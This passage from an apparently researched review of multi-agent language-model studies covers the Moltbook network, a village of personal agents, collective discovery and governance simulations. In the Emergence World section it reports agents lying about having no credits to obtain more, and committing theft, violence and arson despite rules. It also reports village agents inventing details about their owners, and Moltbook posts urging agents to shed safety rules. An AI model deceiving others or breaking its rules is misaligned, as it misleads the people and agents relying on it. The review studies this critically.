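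In the first version, irregular accounts also wrote more promotional posts and more often had owners with no followers on X, which supported the classification by timing. In the revised version, which had more data, neither the content of posts nor ownership supported it.

Other evidence of human control is stronger because it doesn't depend on the CoV. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names and duplicate texts, in 13.7% of agents. They also found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents can post at any hour. Owners clearly shaped much of what happened on Moltbook, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

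### Where the famous posts came from

Li also identified the first account to raise each of six themes that had attracted attention. The accounts that introduced consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human post came from an account whose timing fell in the unclear range. Li couldn't classify the accounts that introduced the secret language and the phrase "my human", but "my human" also appears in the topics Moltbook suggests to agents.

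None of the six started with a clearly autonomous account, which Li treats as strong evidence that people staged them. However, only 15.3% of classifiable authors counted as autonomous, so a random sample of four would contain no autonomous authors about half the time ($0.847^4 \approx 0.51$).

The themes also became rarer after the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% of posts to 0.18%, and anti-human content from 0.43% to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the platform rather than to owners, also fell almost fourfold, so a drop doesn't show that people had been sustaining a theme. Some themes may have been passing fads, and tens of thousands of new accounts had arrived in the meantime.

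It is still likely that a person helped found the Church of Molt. Its founder's CoV was above 2, and anyone with an agent's access key could post under its name. There is no good evidence that agents founded the religion by themselves, even if Li's opposite conclusion is too confident.

### Many comments, few conversations

Several research groups collected Moltbook's public data and measured who replied to whom. The largest dataset, in *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), combines ten public sources.

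| Study | Accounts | Period | Posts | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 27,269 | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 | 4.1% |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 38,830 post authors | Launch to 8 February | 290,251 | Not reported |
| Ning Li, revised | 55,932 | Launch to 10 February | 226,938 | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 | 27 January to 28 February | 1,044,201 | 2.9% |

Reciprocity measures how often agents comment on the posts or comments of agents that have commented on theirs. The studies calculate it somewhat differently, but all three figures are very low. Ning Li gives 20–30% for typical human social networks. Comparing Moltbook with those networks exaggerates the difference, because they include friendships, whereas most contacts on Moltbook began when an agent commented on a stranger's new post. A forum such as Reddit would be a fairer comparison.

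Zhang and colleagues compare the depth of conversations on Moltbook with Reddit, where threads often go more than ten replies deep. On Moltbook, 88.8% of comments answered the original post directly, and no thread went deeper than four. About half of all comments were exact duplicates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. Nearly half of the submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation, although one automated account had reserved 30% of submolts, most of which never received a post.

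The datasets differ on some basic facts, such as the share of posts without comments, which is 19% in Li, Li and Zhou's data, 55% in Zhang and colleagues' and 66% in *MoltNet*. The studies cover different periods, and Li, Li and Zhou removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times. Spam matters a great deal, because 57% of all posts in *MoltNet* are commands for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. These commands made up 96% of posts on 9 February.

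Votes are even less reliable. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' data, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had a score of 730,718, about 27 times the number of agents they observed. Another post contained working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system with 50 simultaneous requests. Three of the four highest-scoring posts came from accounts that Ning Li identifies as part of the comment farm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform rewarded posts urging agents to break free of their safety rules, but someone may have inflated the scores.

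### Whether agents changed one another

Li, Li and Zhou asked whether taking part in Moltbook changes what an agent writes. They converted each post into a vector representing its meaning. After the first few days, the average vector hardly changed from day to day, so the overall mix of topics was stable. Individual posts remained very different from one another, and agents didn't move toward the average over time.

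To test the effect of votes, the researchers divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten. They compared the average vector of the current block, $c_{\text{now}}$, with that of the next, $c_{\text{next}}$. They also averaged the best-rated 30% of the current block, $c_{\text{top}}$, and the worst-rated 30%, $c_{\text{bot}}$. With $d$ as the distance between two vectors, they calculated

$$NP = [d(c_{\text{next}}, c_{\text{bot}}) - d(c_{\text{now}}, c_{\text{bot}})] - [d(c_{\text{next}}, c_{\text{top}}) - d(c_{\text{now}}, c_{\text{top}})].$$

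A positive value means the agent moved toward its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. The values clustered around zero and looked almost the same after the researchers randomly shuffled the votes. Commenting on another agent's post had no visible effect either. The commenter's next 20 posts were no closer to that post's subject than its previous 20 had been.

Accounts didn't stay influential for long. The researchers ranked them each day with PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from accounts that receive attention. The top accounts changed from day to day, and their share of total PageRank fell sharply after the first few days.

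To look for shared memory, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those received comments that referred to any users or posts, and only one received valid references. This is weak evidence against shared memory, because agents that didn't answer may still have known an answer.

The vote and comment tests are better, since both have a baseline. But they cover only accounts that posted often, which probably include many scripts. A script that advertises a token will keep advertising it regardless of votes. The tests also measure only subject matter, so an agent could have learned to be more polite or to avoid a scam without changing the result. The study covers less than two weeks.

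*MoltNet* reaches the opposite conclusion about votes. Feng and colleagues calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most popular one. This share was about 60% for the agents with the most votes and fell to about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. The researchers interpret this as a strong response to reward. Yet if votes were pure luck, an agent with many posts would on average write about half of them after its most popular one, and an agent with three posts would write a third. A share of 60% means popular agents had their biggest success fairly early, perhaps because early posts had less competition.

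Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents strayed further from their stated personality after their most popular post. But agents strayed from it over time anyway, and the study did not measure the change after an ordinary post for comparison. Li, Li and Zhou's result on this question is more convincing because they used a shuffled baseline.

### A society or the look of one

*MoltNet* has better evidence that agents noticed what others were doing. When mbc-20 commands flooded the site, agents in submolts devoted to other subjects complained. One wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". The researchers found 305 complaints among 886 posts discussing the scheme, some in submolts the spam hadn't reached. They call this norm enforcement, but there were about 2,000 commands for every complaint, and the study doesn't show that complaining stopped anyone.

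Feng and colleagues also used a language model to look for recurring types of post, and found at least one in 69% of the larger submolts. They regard these as community norms. But agents could produce the same pattern by each reading the submolt's name and description, without reading one another's posts.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a population a society. For Feng and colleagues, it is enough that agents show collective patterns resembling human ones, such as shared formats, complaints and quarrels that spread through a thread. Li, Li and Zhou require that interaction cause lasting changes in members' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues use both standards in one paper, describing an "emergent society" based on what agents wrote and an "illusion of sociality" based on how they replied.

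Zhang and colleagues found the same token command 2,411 times under 136 names and treat it as manipulation by people running groups of accounts. Li, Li and Zhou instead say the token commands emerged spontaneously, and take them as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is something to gain. Manipulation fits the evidence better, because independent agents would be unlikely to produce so many identical texts under numbered names.

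Moltbook meets a minimal definition of an agent society, since its agents could read and answer one another. Evidence that this contact created institutions or changed the agents is weak. No study compared the site with an isolated baseline, such as the same agents writing to an empty forum. Language-model agents can influence one another, despite the lack of lasting influence on Moltbook. They clearly did in the naming game, where each prompt included the agent's recent encounters. On Moltbook, an agent that ran again hours later might have had nothing in its prompt about its last conversation.

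### 239 agents in a Californian village

In June 2026, a smaller experiment gave agents known owners and practical work. It took place at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Healdsburg, California, with talks, shared meals and workshops. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, a first-hand report by the organisers, describes 239 agents, each serving one resident. Residents sent them 4,866 messages over four weeks, about 20 per agent. At first, these were mostly practical questions about dinner or the calendar.

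The agents also looked for people their owners might want to meet. Residents gave them 505 wishes, from finding a co-founder to selling a spare bottle of milk. A matching service used these and the residents' profiles to find possible connections. Two agents then negotiated over each connection, and either could ask questions or refuse.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible connections | 9,688 |
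| Suggested to residents | 572 |
| Accepted by both residents | 147 |

Most negotiations ended within two exchanges. For accepted connections, meaning those where the two people started chatting, the median negotiation took 4.9 seconds, while the people took a median of 20 hours to agree. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes these connections as 147 meetings in person, which the organisers don't report.

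Huxiu also writes that the agents drafted a charter spontaneously. According to Cosmos Institute, a resident built the forum, where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution". Cosmos Institute doesn't say who proposed the constitution or whether any agent followed it. Authorship could be confusing even in this small community, and Huxiu describes a discussion in which two apparent participants were posting from the same account.

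Agents had more tangible power over a community fund. Residents created 82 AI personas called Sims, which judged 35 proposals in ten rounds of $1,000 each. Each Sim assessed the proposals independently, and a program combined their ratings, so the process was closer to a poll than a debate. The money went to projects including a sauna, 3D-printer filament and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. Residents didn't confirm the final decisions made on their behalf.

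Some problems arose even though each agent was trying to help its owner. Together, the agents used up the credits that paid for everyone's model calls, and some residents received more promising introductions than they had time for. Agents also invented personal details about their owners.

The village has an advantage over Moltbook because two people's decision to talk is a result outside the agents' own text. But residents meet many people anyway. In a plan published beforehand, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than those with dormant agents. The organisers' report doesn't include that comparison, and it leaves for a future village the question of whether the introductions led to useful relationships or collaborations.

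## 2026: whether a larger population achieves more

The output of the agents at Edge Esmeralda could be measured by the possible connections they found or by the chats that followed, which were far fewer. Twice as many agents would probably have raised both numbers, so anyone who claims that a larger population achieves more has to specify what grew.

Total activity counts everything agents produce, including repeats. A count of distinct results includes each discovery once, however many agents make it. The best single result is the highest-scoring one that any agent reached, such as the densest packing or the smallest program. The most demanding measure counts only results that no agent could reach alone. The other three measures can rise without any contact between agents.

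Total activity is the easiest measure of what a population achieves, but also the most misleading. *TerraLingua* (2026) starts with 20 agents in a world where they search for food, reproduce and leave written notes. When agents could write notes but never see any, populations lasted longer than in the standard version (an average of 2,251 time steps, compared with 1,671) and produced a very large number of notes in total. But each agent wrote an average of only 3.3 notes, compared with 5.3 when agents could read and build on one another's.

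### What agents find without contact

Suppose an isolated agent finds item $i$ with probability $p_i$. All $N$ agents miss the item with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, so the expected number of distinct items they find between them is

$$D(N) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^N\right].$$

In a hypothetical world with 1,000 items, an agent finds each of 100 easy items with probability 0.3 and each of 200 hard ones with probability 0.03. No agent can find the other 700.

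| Isolated agents | Total finds | Distinct items | Most items found by one agent | Items out of reach of a lone agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 360 | 150 | About 44 | 0 |
| 49 | 1,764 | 255 | About 48 | 0 |
| 500 | 18,000 | 300 | About 52 | 0 |

Every measure except the last rises, although no agent has seen another's work. *Project Sid* provides a real example, in which 49 isolated Minecraft agents collected 320 items. The formula produces both the early growth in distinct items and the later slowdown, though someone who saw only the count might credit the growth to cooperation and blame the slowdown on poor coordination. A growth curve can therefore be evidence of a benefit from contact only if there is an isolated baseline at each population size.

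The baseline also needs several runs, because one agent's total doesn't determine the curve. If all agents were identical and always found the same 36 items, 500 of them would still find 36. Agents that share a base model fall between this case and the one in the table.

A curve that levels off is just as ambiguous, because the curve alone doesn't show the cause. In simple rule-based populations, Wu and Xiao found that the combined accuracy of independent judgements rose as the population grew. When agents saw earlier answers before giving their own, the group never provided more information than about four independent signals. Wu and Xiao list three reasons why a result can change with population size: contact reaches fewer decisions, agents don't use the information they receive, or the measurement itself creates the change.

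### The Superminds Test

The *Superminds Test*, from April 2026, tested Moltbook for the most demanding kind of result, correct answers to expert-level problems. Li and colleagues used their disguised test posts to ask 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A language model judged whether any comment contained the right answer and whether the thread as a whole reached it. For comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Moltbook's agents often use, answered the same questions alone.

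| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 that drew comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| At least one comment was right | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| The thread converged on the right answer | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The other 98.4% of questions received no comments. Even if all 35 threads had reached the right answer, Moltbook would have scored 1.6%, far below either model. The results for all questions therefore mainly measure how rarely agents answered.

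The results for the 35 questions are a fairer comparison of ability, but they are weak evidence. The threads got three questions right, GPT-5.2 five and Sonnet 4.6 seven, and differences this small could easily be chance. In another part of the study, GPT-5.2 answered the same questions alone and got only three right, the same as the threads. Both models also ran with their reasoning switched off, which made them a weaker baseline than they could have been.

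Li and colleagues then tested whether the discussions were useful to a reader. They removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models along with the questions. According to the paper's table, three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse, though the caption and text give different counts. The changes ranged from a gain of 8.6 percentage points for GPT-5.1 (three more correct answers) to a loss of 11.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (four fewer). A consistent benefit is unlikely, since a judge model rated 76.5% of the comments as superficial or irrelevant and only 3.6% as containing correct reasoning.

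Two easier tasks help explain the failure. One used 103 school-level arithmetic problems whose facts were spread over several comments. For example, a post asked for a basketball player's total score, and separate comments said that she had played for four years, played 40 games a year, and scored 21 points a game. Regular agents did not reply to 93 of the posts. They left 17 comments on the other ten. Twelve of those comments attempted a solution, and 11 of the solutions were right.

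The other task only required agents to continue a count, for example by replying "2" to a post that started at 1. Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply. The other 15 posts drew 17 comments. Six gave the right number, ten were off-topic or spam, and one had the wrong format.

Li and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone, and that the main obstacle is sparse and shallow interaction. The evidence supports this for Moltbook, but it reflects the agents' participation more than their ability. Nobody had asked the agents to solve problems, and they gained nothing by doing so. Many probably never saw the questions among the site's other posts. Agents that tried the arithmetic problems almost always combined the scattered facts correctly. The counting task gives less evidence of ability, since most replies ignored the thread they were in.

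The test also covered only one population, so it can't show whether a Moltbook with a tenth as many agents would have done better or worse.

### An open platform with a shared task

EinsteinArena is also open to anyone's agents, but its agents work on unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has a program that scores solutions, a public leaderboard and a forum. Agents can download the best solutions so far and build on them. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that agents had improved on the best known results for 11 of 15 problems by May 2026, about two months after the launch.

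Their main example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 593 balls. Agents on the platform tried to fit 594 and were scored on the total remaining overlap. Several made small improvements to an arrangement with an overlap of about 0.156. An agent called alpha_omega_agents then submitted a different arrangement, with an overlap of 0.0119, which others refined. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, switched to a formula that was easier to optimise and noticed that many of the resulting values were close to whole numbers. Rounding them produced an exact solution with no overlap. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend this work, which raised the record to 604.

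The record is a single best result. The sequence of submissions is good evidence that agents built on one another's work, but it doesn't establish that they needed to, because there was no comparison with the same agents working alone for as long. The platform also doesn't require agents' owners to identify themselves, so it is unclear how much the owners helped. Some of the other records are tiny improvements, such as a change in the seventh decimal place for packing 21 circles into a rectangle.

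### Five agents in contact against 33 apart

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) provide the missing baseline in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They ran identical agents either alone or in teams that shared a message log and a record of scores. Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Solo agents attempted each game 64 times, and teams of each size attempted it 20 times.

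| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: at least one solves the game | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| In contact: at least one solves the game | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Isolated agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

One game, LP85, comes close to the most demanding measure. No solo agent solved it in 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time. The highest solo success rate compatible with 64 failures, at 95% confidence, is about 4.6%. At that rate, five isolated agents would have a 21% chance of at least one success, far below the teams' 65%. Even with five times as many moves, a solo agent's success rate never exceeded 10%.

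The gain was concentrated in a few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 at least once, although they got further on average in 18. They also wrote nearly twice as much text as five isolated agents, but isolated agents would have needed almost five times as much text as the teams to match their success rate. When each member got only a fifth of the usual moves, the team did worse than a single agent with the full allowance. Newer models solve these games easily, so the benefit applies to tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

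The team also prompted the agents to choose different approaches, report their evidence, adopt another agent's method only if it was clearly better, and keep some variation even then. The variety of approaches therefore came from the prompt and did not emerge on its own.

A second task was to pack irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. Twenty teams of three competed with 60 solo agents, and both sides had three hours. The best team filled 94.5% of the space on average, and the best solo agent filled 88.3%. In the winning team, one agent suggested placing pieces where they would touch as many others as possible, but its own version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log and made it fast enough to test every orientation. A third extended it to count contact with the walls.

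Park, Kontonis and colleagues argue that contact helps when agents can check whether a shared result is an improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where feedback may not reliably rank unfinished solutions, teams of two did no better than two isolated agents. Checking was also important in Zhuang's *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), in which small models solved mathematics problems, checked one another's solutions, stored the approved ones in a shared memory and trained on them. Their scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points on average, and tests of the system's parts showed that peer checking was the main cause.

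Agents that work as a team can still get stuck. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four isolated agents and a team of four on programming and model-training tasks. Progress generally slowed in all three settings as the agents' histories grew and their changes became smaller. The remedy was to restart with only the best solution so far. On one programming task, agents that had already stalled made 30 more attempts each, either with their history or after a restart.

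| | Gain with history kept | Gain after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four isolated agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Restarting cost slightly more than half as much as continuing because the prompts were shorter. The team's lead over the isolated agents after a restart is uncertain, since each figure averages only three runs and the team's results varied widely. In the study's main comparison, the team restarted three times and the isolated agents never did, so the team's higher scores there can't all be attributed to contact between agents.

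### Which searches gain from contact

How much contact can help also depends on how the possible solutions are related. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of search.

| Search | Example | More agents | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated guesses | An unknown password | Help | Only avoids repeats |
| Fixed sequence | Each step reveals the next | Don't help | Doesn't help |
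| Branching tree | Locating a faulty component | Help | Helps less as the search gets deeper |
| Reusable parts | Finding which settings cause a fault | Help | Helps most |

In the last case, ruling out one setting eliminates every combination that contains it, including combinations that other agents are considering. Suppose each wrong idea branches into $b$ new ones per round, an agent receives results from $d$ others, and each result eliminates a given wrong idea with probability $q$. If each agent runs one test per round, the number of wrong ideas is multiplied each round by roughly

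$$r = b(1-q)^d.$$

With $b = 2$ and $q = 0.1$, wrong ideas multiply at $d = 6$, where $r$ is 1.06, and die out at $d = 7$, where $r$ is 0.96. Populations of 40 rule-based agents closely followed the researchers' predictions.

Language-model agents fitted the theory less well. They sometimes did not share results with their neighbours, followed one another toward the same options, or chose tests that suited them individually but limited the benefit to the group. Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of contact but kept the population at 40, so they did not test whether more agents would have helped.

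What agents share can matter more than how much they share. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which agents combine elements to discover new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. The score is the number of elements, out of 720, that at least one agent finds. A program selects which discoveries to pass on to which agents. The best programs shared rare or recent discoveries and sent failed combinations to agents that might otherwise try them.

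Groups of ten found 88 elements on average with the most successful sharing programs. When the researchers kept the same message schedule but chose the contents at random, the average fell to 67, about the same as with no sharing. These agents mostly followed a formula that imitates human choices, but groups of language-model agents also did 16% better with the programs than with simpler sharing schemes.

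Research on this kind of game with language models began with much narrower questions about who should talk to whom. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) tested groups of six agents, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, that were either in constant contact or split into pairs that visited one another. Colas and colleagues cite it among studies that generally found occasional contact more productive than continuous sharing.

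### Few studies vary the population

Only a handful of open-ended studies from 2025 and 2026 measure invention or discovery at several population sizes, and they measure different things.

| Study | Sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Park, Kontonis and colleagues | 3 and 5 agents | Success rose from 4.6% to 8.0%, and from 1.4% to 2.2% without contact |
| Colas and colleagues | 6, 10 and 20 mostly rule-based agents | Advantage of good sharing programs rose from 17% to 33% to 49% |
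| *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | Groups of 3 to 7 | Variety of proposals rose by 7.4% |
| Earle and colleagues | 10, 100 and 1,000 personas | Variety of images rose slightly, recognisable objects hardly changed |

The results from Colas and colleagues are the most encouraging for larger populations, because the advantage of well-chosen sharing grew with each increase in size. But the sharing program has access to all of each agent's information, which would be harder to arrange in a large population working on a real research problem.

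*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, with 50 proposals per topic at each group size. By one measure, the effective number of distinct proposals among the 50 rose only from 3.09 with groups of three to 3.32 with groups of seven. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) attributes such limits to the similar outputs of identical agents. In its test of voting on multiple answers, the setup with the most independent contributions was the most accurate, at 87.5%, compared with 81.3% for the one with the fewest.

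The largest comparison is *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), which recreated Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing among random variations. In the recreation, agents did the choosing and built on one another's published images. The researchers varied the number of personas from 10 to 1,000 but ran only ten agents at a time, so they tested the effect of a more varied population rather than of more agents working at once.

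Giving the agents 1,000 personas instead of none increased the visual variety of the images by about 8% and the variety of their subjects by about 5%. A score for how well the collection covered 1,824 kinds of everyday object barely changed, from 0.087 without personas to 0.088 with 1,000. Some of the extra variety was of doubtful value, because larger sets of personas left more nondescript and noisy images in the collection. Random choices matched agents without personas on both measures of variety, or nearly so, so more varied images don't necessarily mean that the agents discovered more.

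## 2026: rules, enforcement and cooperation as populations grow

Agents that search for proofs or images rarely interfere with one another, but agents that share a limited supply of fish, money or computing time do, because whatever one takes is gone for the rest. Human groups handle such conflicts with institutions, including catch limits, markets, courts and records of who cheated. Most tests of these institutions among language-model agents have involved five to ten agents, and many of these small societies failed.

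### A lake for five

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a standard test whose rules *Theory of Scene* (2026) summarises. Agents share a pool of up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take. Whatever remains doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Agents can negotiate between rounds, and a game lasts at most 12 rounds.

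If five agents each take 10 fish from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock grows back to only 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and the third harvest empties the lake.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario in the original study ended in collapse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they take.

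In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five newer agents the power to make binding laws for the lake. Each agent needs seven fish per round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. After a harvest, agents may propose laws as short Python programs. The system previews each law's effects, the agents vote, and approved laws run automatically in all later rounds. Rehm tested eight models, with five games per model in each condition.

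| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch (35 needed) | Nobody starved, no laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Only the first row shows a sizeable gain, and that gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A group also counts as a success if it expelled members before anyone starved.

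On the smallest lake, a group without savings had to expel someone or let members starve. Agents often drafted laws to expel someone and then rejected them. Laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 17% of all proposals, and 1.6% of these laws passed. In a separate test with one fixed law, agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled and 55% of the time when the expulsion would only happen in a later round.

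Two changes each raised the success rate on the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. The first let agents reason at length before they proposed and voted, and all eleven groups that succeeded this way had expelled members. The second gave each group a treasury of 100 units at the start, which let ten of the eleven successful groups keep all their members. The other 29 groups with a treasury failed.

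Agents' willingness to make sacrifices also depends heavily on the prompt. In Rehm's test, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. In the Energy Society, the five-agent simulation mentioned earlier, Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximize either their own energy or the group's. Agents given the group goal donated energy to revive others, sometimes at the cost of their own survival.

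More capable agents don't necessarily share resources better. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that the effect of greater capability depends on how much of the resource there is per agent. Model diversity and further learning made agents overload the resource more often when it was scarce, but brought overload close to zero when it was plentiful.

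Copies of one model can also leave a resource partly unused because they all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a remedy for groups of nine. With one model, giving each agent a different number raised average completions from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered them to 5.12. A second model also improved with different numbers, but two others showed no significant change.

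### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared towns that differed only in their base model. Each town had ten agents with the same set of roles, the same starting resources and more than 120 tools, and was due to run for 15 days. A constitution and the agents' prompts prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but nobody enforced these rules. Agents could change the constitution at the town hall with 70% of the vote. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

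| Base model | Survivors | Punches, thefts and arson | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Over 680 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within 4 days | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 237 | 15 |

The crime counts for the four single-model towns come from Euronews (2026) because the paper shows them only as curves. Each row describes one run. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran every town "several times" with the same general outcome, but they don't report how many runs they did or how much the results varied. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the study as one run per model.

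The amount of crime in a town had little to do with how many agents died. No agents died in the most violent town, while one of the most peaceful towns lost its whole population. Hyland-Wood and colleagues infer from the original logs that agents died from lack of energy, so the violence in the Grok town probably didn't kill its residents directly.

The Claude town also had problems that its crime count doesn't reflect. Agents there told others they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the town's ledger showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases, more than in any other town. The town's agents also cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which counts as rubber-stamping on the researchers' scale. The study didn't measure whether agents obeyed the articles they added.

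Crimes made up 0.4% of Grok agents' actions in the mixed town and 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the surrounding population affects an agent's behavior, but a difference in roles could also explain it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs, using a newer Grok model and shorter runs. In one set of 26 runs, a single agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Its profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". In the original mixed-model town, Anchor ran on Gemini, so the Grok agents there did not include the character that committed most of the crimes in those 26 runs.

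A single run of the rebuilt town can also mislead, since three runs under identical rules ranged from 0 to 33 crimes and from two to seven survivors.

### Punishing an offender who doesn't mind

The researchers used the rebuilt town to test enforcement. They designed the record-keeping protocol they tested, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they published their hypotheses in advance and reported every run.

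The protocol stores each action as a signed entry that nobody can alter. Keeping this record without using it made no clear difference to crime. In another experiment, victims and witnesses could report crimes, and the program punished an offender if it could prove the report. In one version, the program relied on witnesses and proved reports about as often as similar crimes are proved in Australia. In the other, it checked the signed record.

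| Total over five runs | Witnesses | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven and punished | 21 | 36 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |

Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments and kept committing crimes. After half of all punishments, the punished agent committed another crime within about an hour of game time. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which it was instructed to seek in its profile. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

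The other agents committed fewer crimes with the signed record, but their prompt also stated that reported crimes are always proven, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the record from that of the statement.

Refusing criminal actions before they took effect necessarily worked in every run, because the program didn't carry them out. One of the eight towns with this rule still collapsed when its agents ran out of energy.

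A program that refuses actions or judges reports also has to be trustworthy. The researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the system. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it followed a script for cheating, its agents committed 71 crimes, and it upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The same cheating achieved nothing when the other organisations also had to check each entry. The design guaranteed most of these results, but the agents' reaction was not scripted. They never proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation, although they could have.

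### The same traders under five market rules

Rules can matter even when there is no offender to restrain. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, held the agents fixed and changed only the rules of a small market. Four buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible gain comes from three trades:

$$(100-30) + (90-45) + (70-65) = 120.$$

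Each combination of model and rule had ten markets of five rounds. The table gives the share of the 120 that the traders achieved.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, matched by a program | 92% | 98% | 64% | 100% | 89% |
| Agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 80% | 89% | 81% | 35% | 72% |
| Sellers post prices | 68% | 75% | 55% | 68% | 67% |
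| Buyers post prices | 68% | 86% | 51% | 60% | 66% |
| Random pairs bargain | 54% | 57% | 33% | 81% | 56% |
| Average | 73% | 81% | 57% | 69% | |

Averages differed by up to 32 percentage points between rules and 24 between models, so the choice of rule mattered at least as much as the choice of model. The best model also depended on the rule. Gemini was best with sealed offers and in bargaining, but by far the worst when agents arrived in turn.

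Some of the difference comes from the trading rules rather than the agents' skill. With random pairs, the buyer at 100 may meet the seller at 85. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade made one, the average gain would be 101, or 84% of the maximum, so Gemini's 81% is close to the best that random pairing allows. With sealed offers, a program matches buyers with sellers, and agents only need to make reasonable offers.

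Rules also affected who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers set the prices, because sellers asked for little, but only 14% when buyers set the prices themselves. The market was tiny and used one set of values, but it clearly shows that a simulation's result can come from rules that its designers treat as a technical detail.

### One agent for each user

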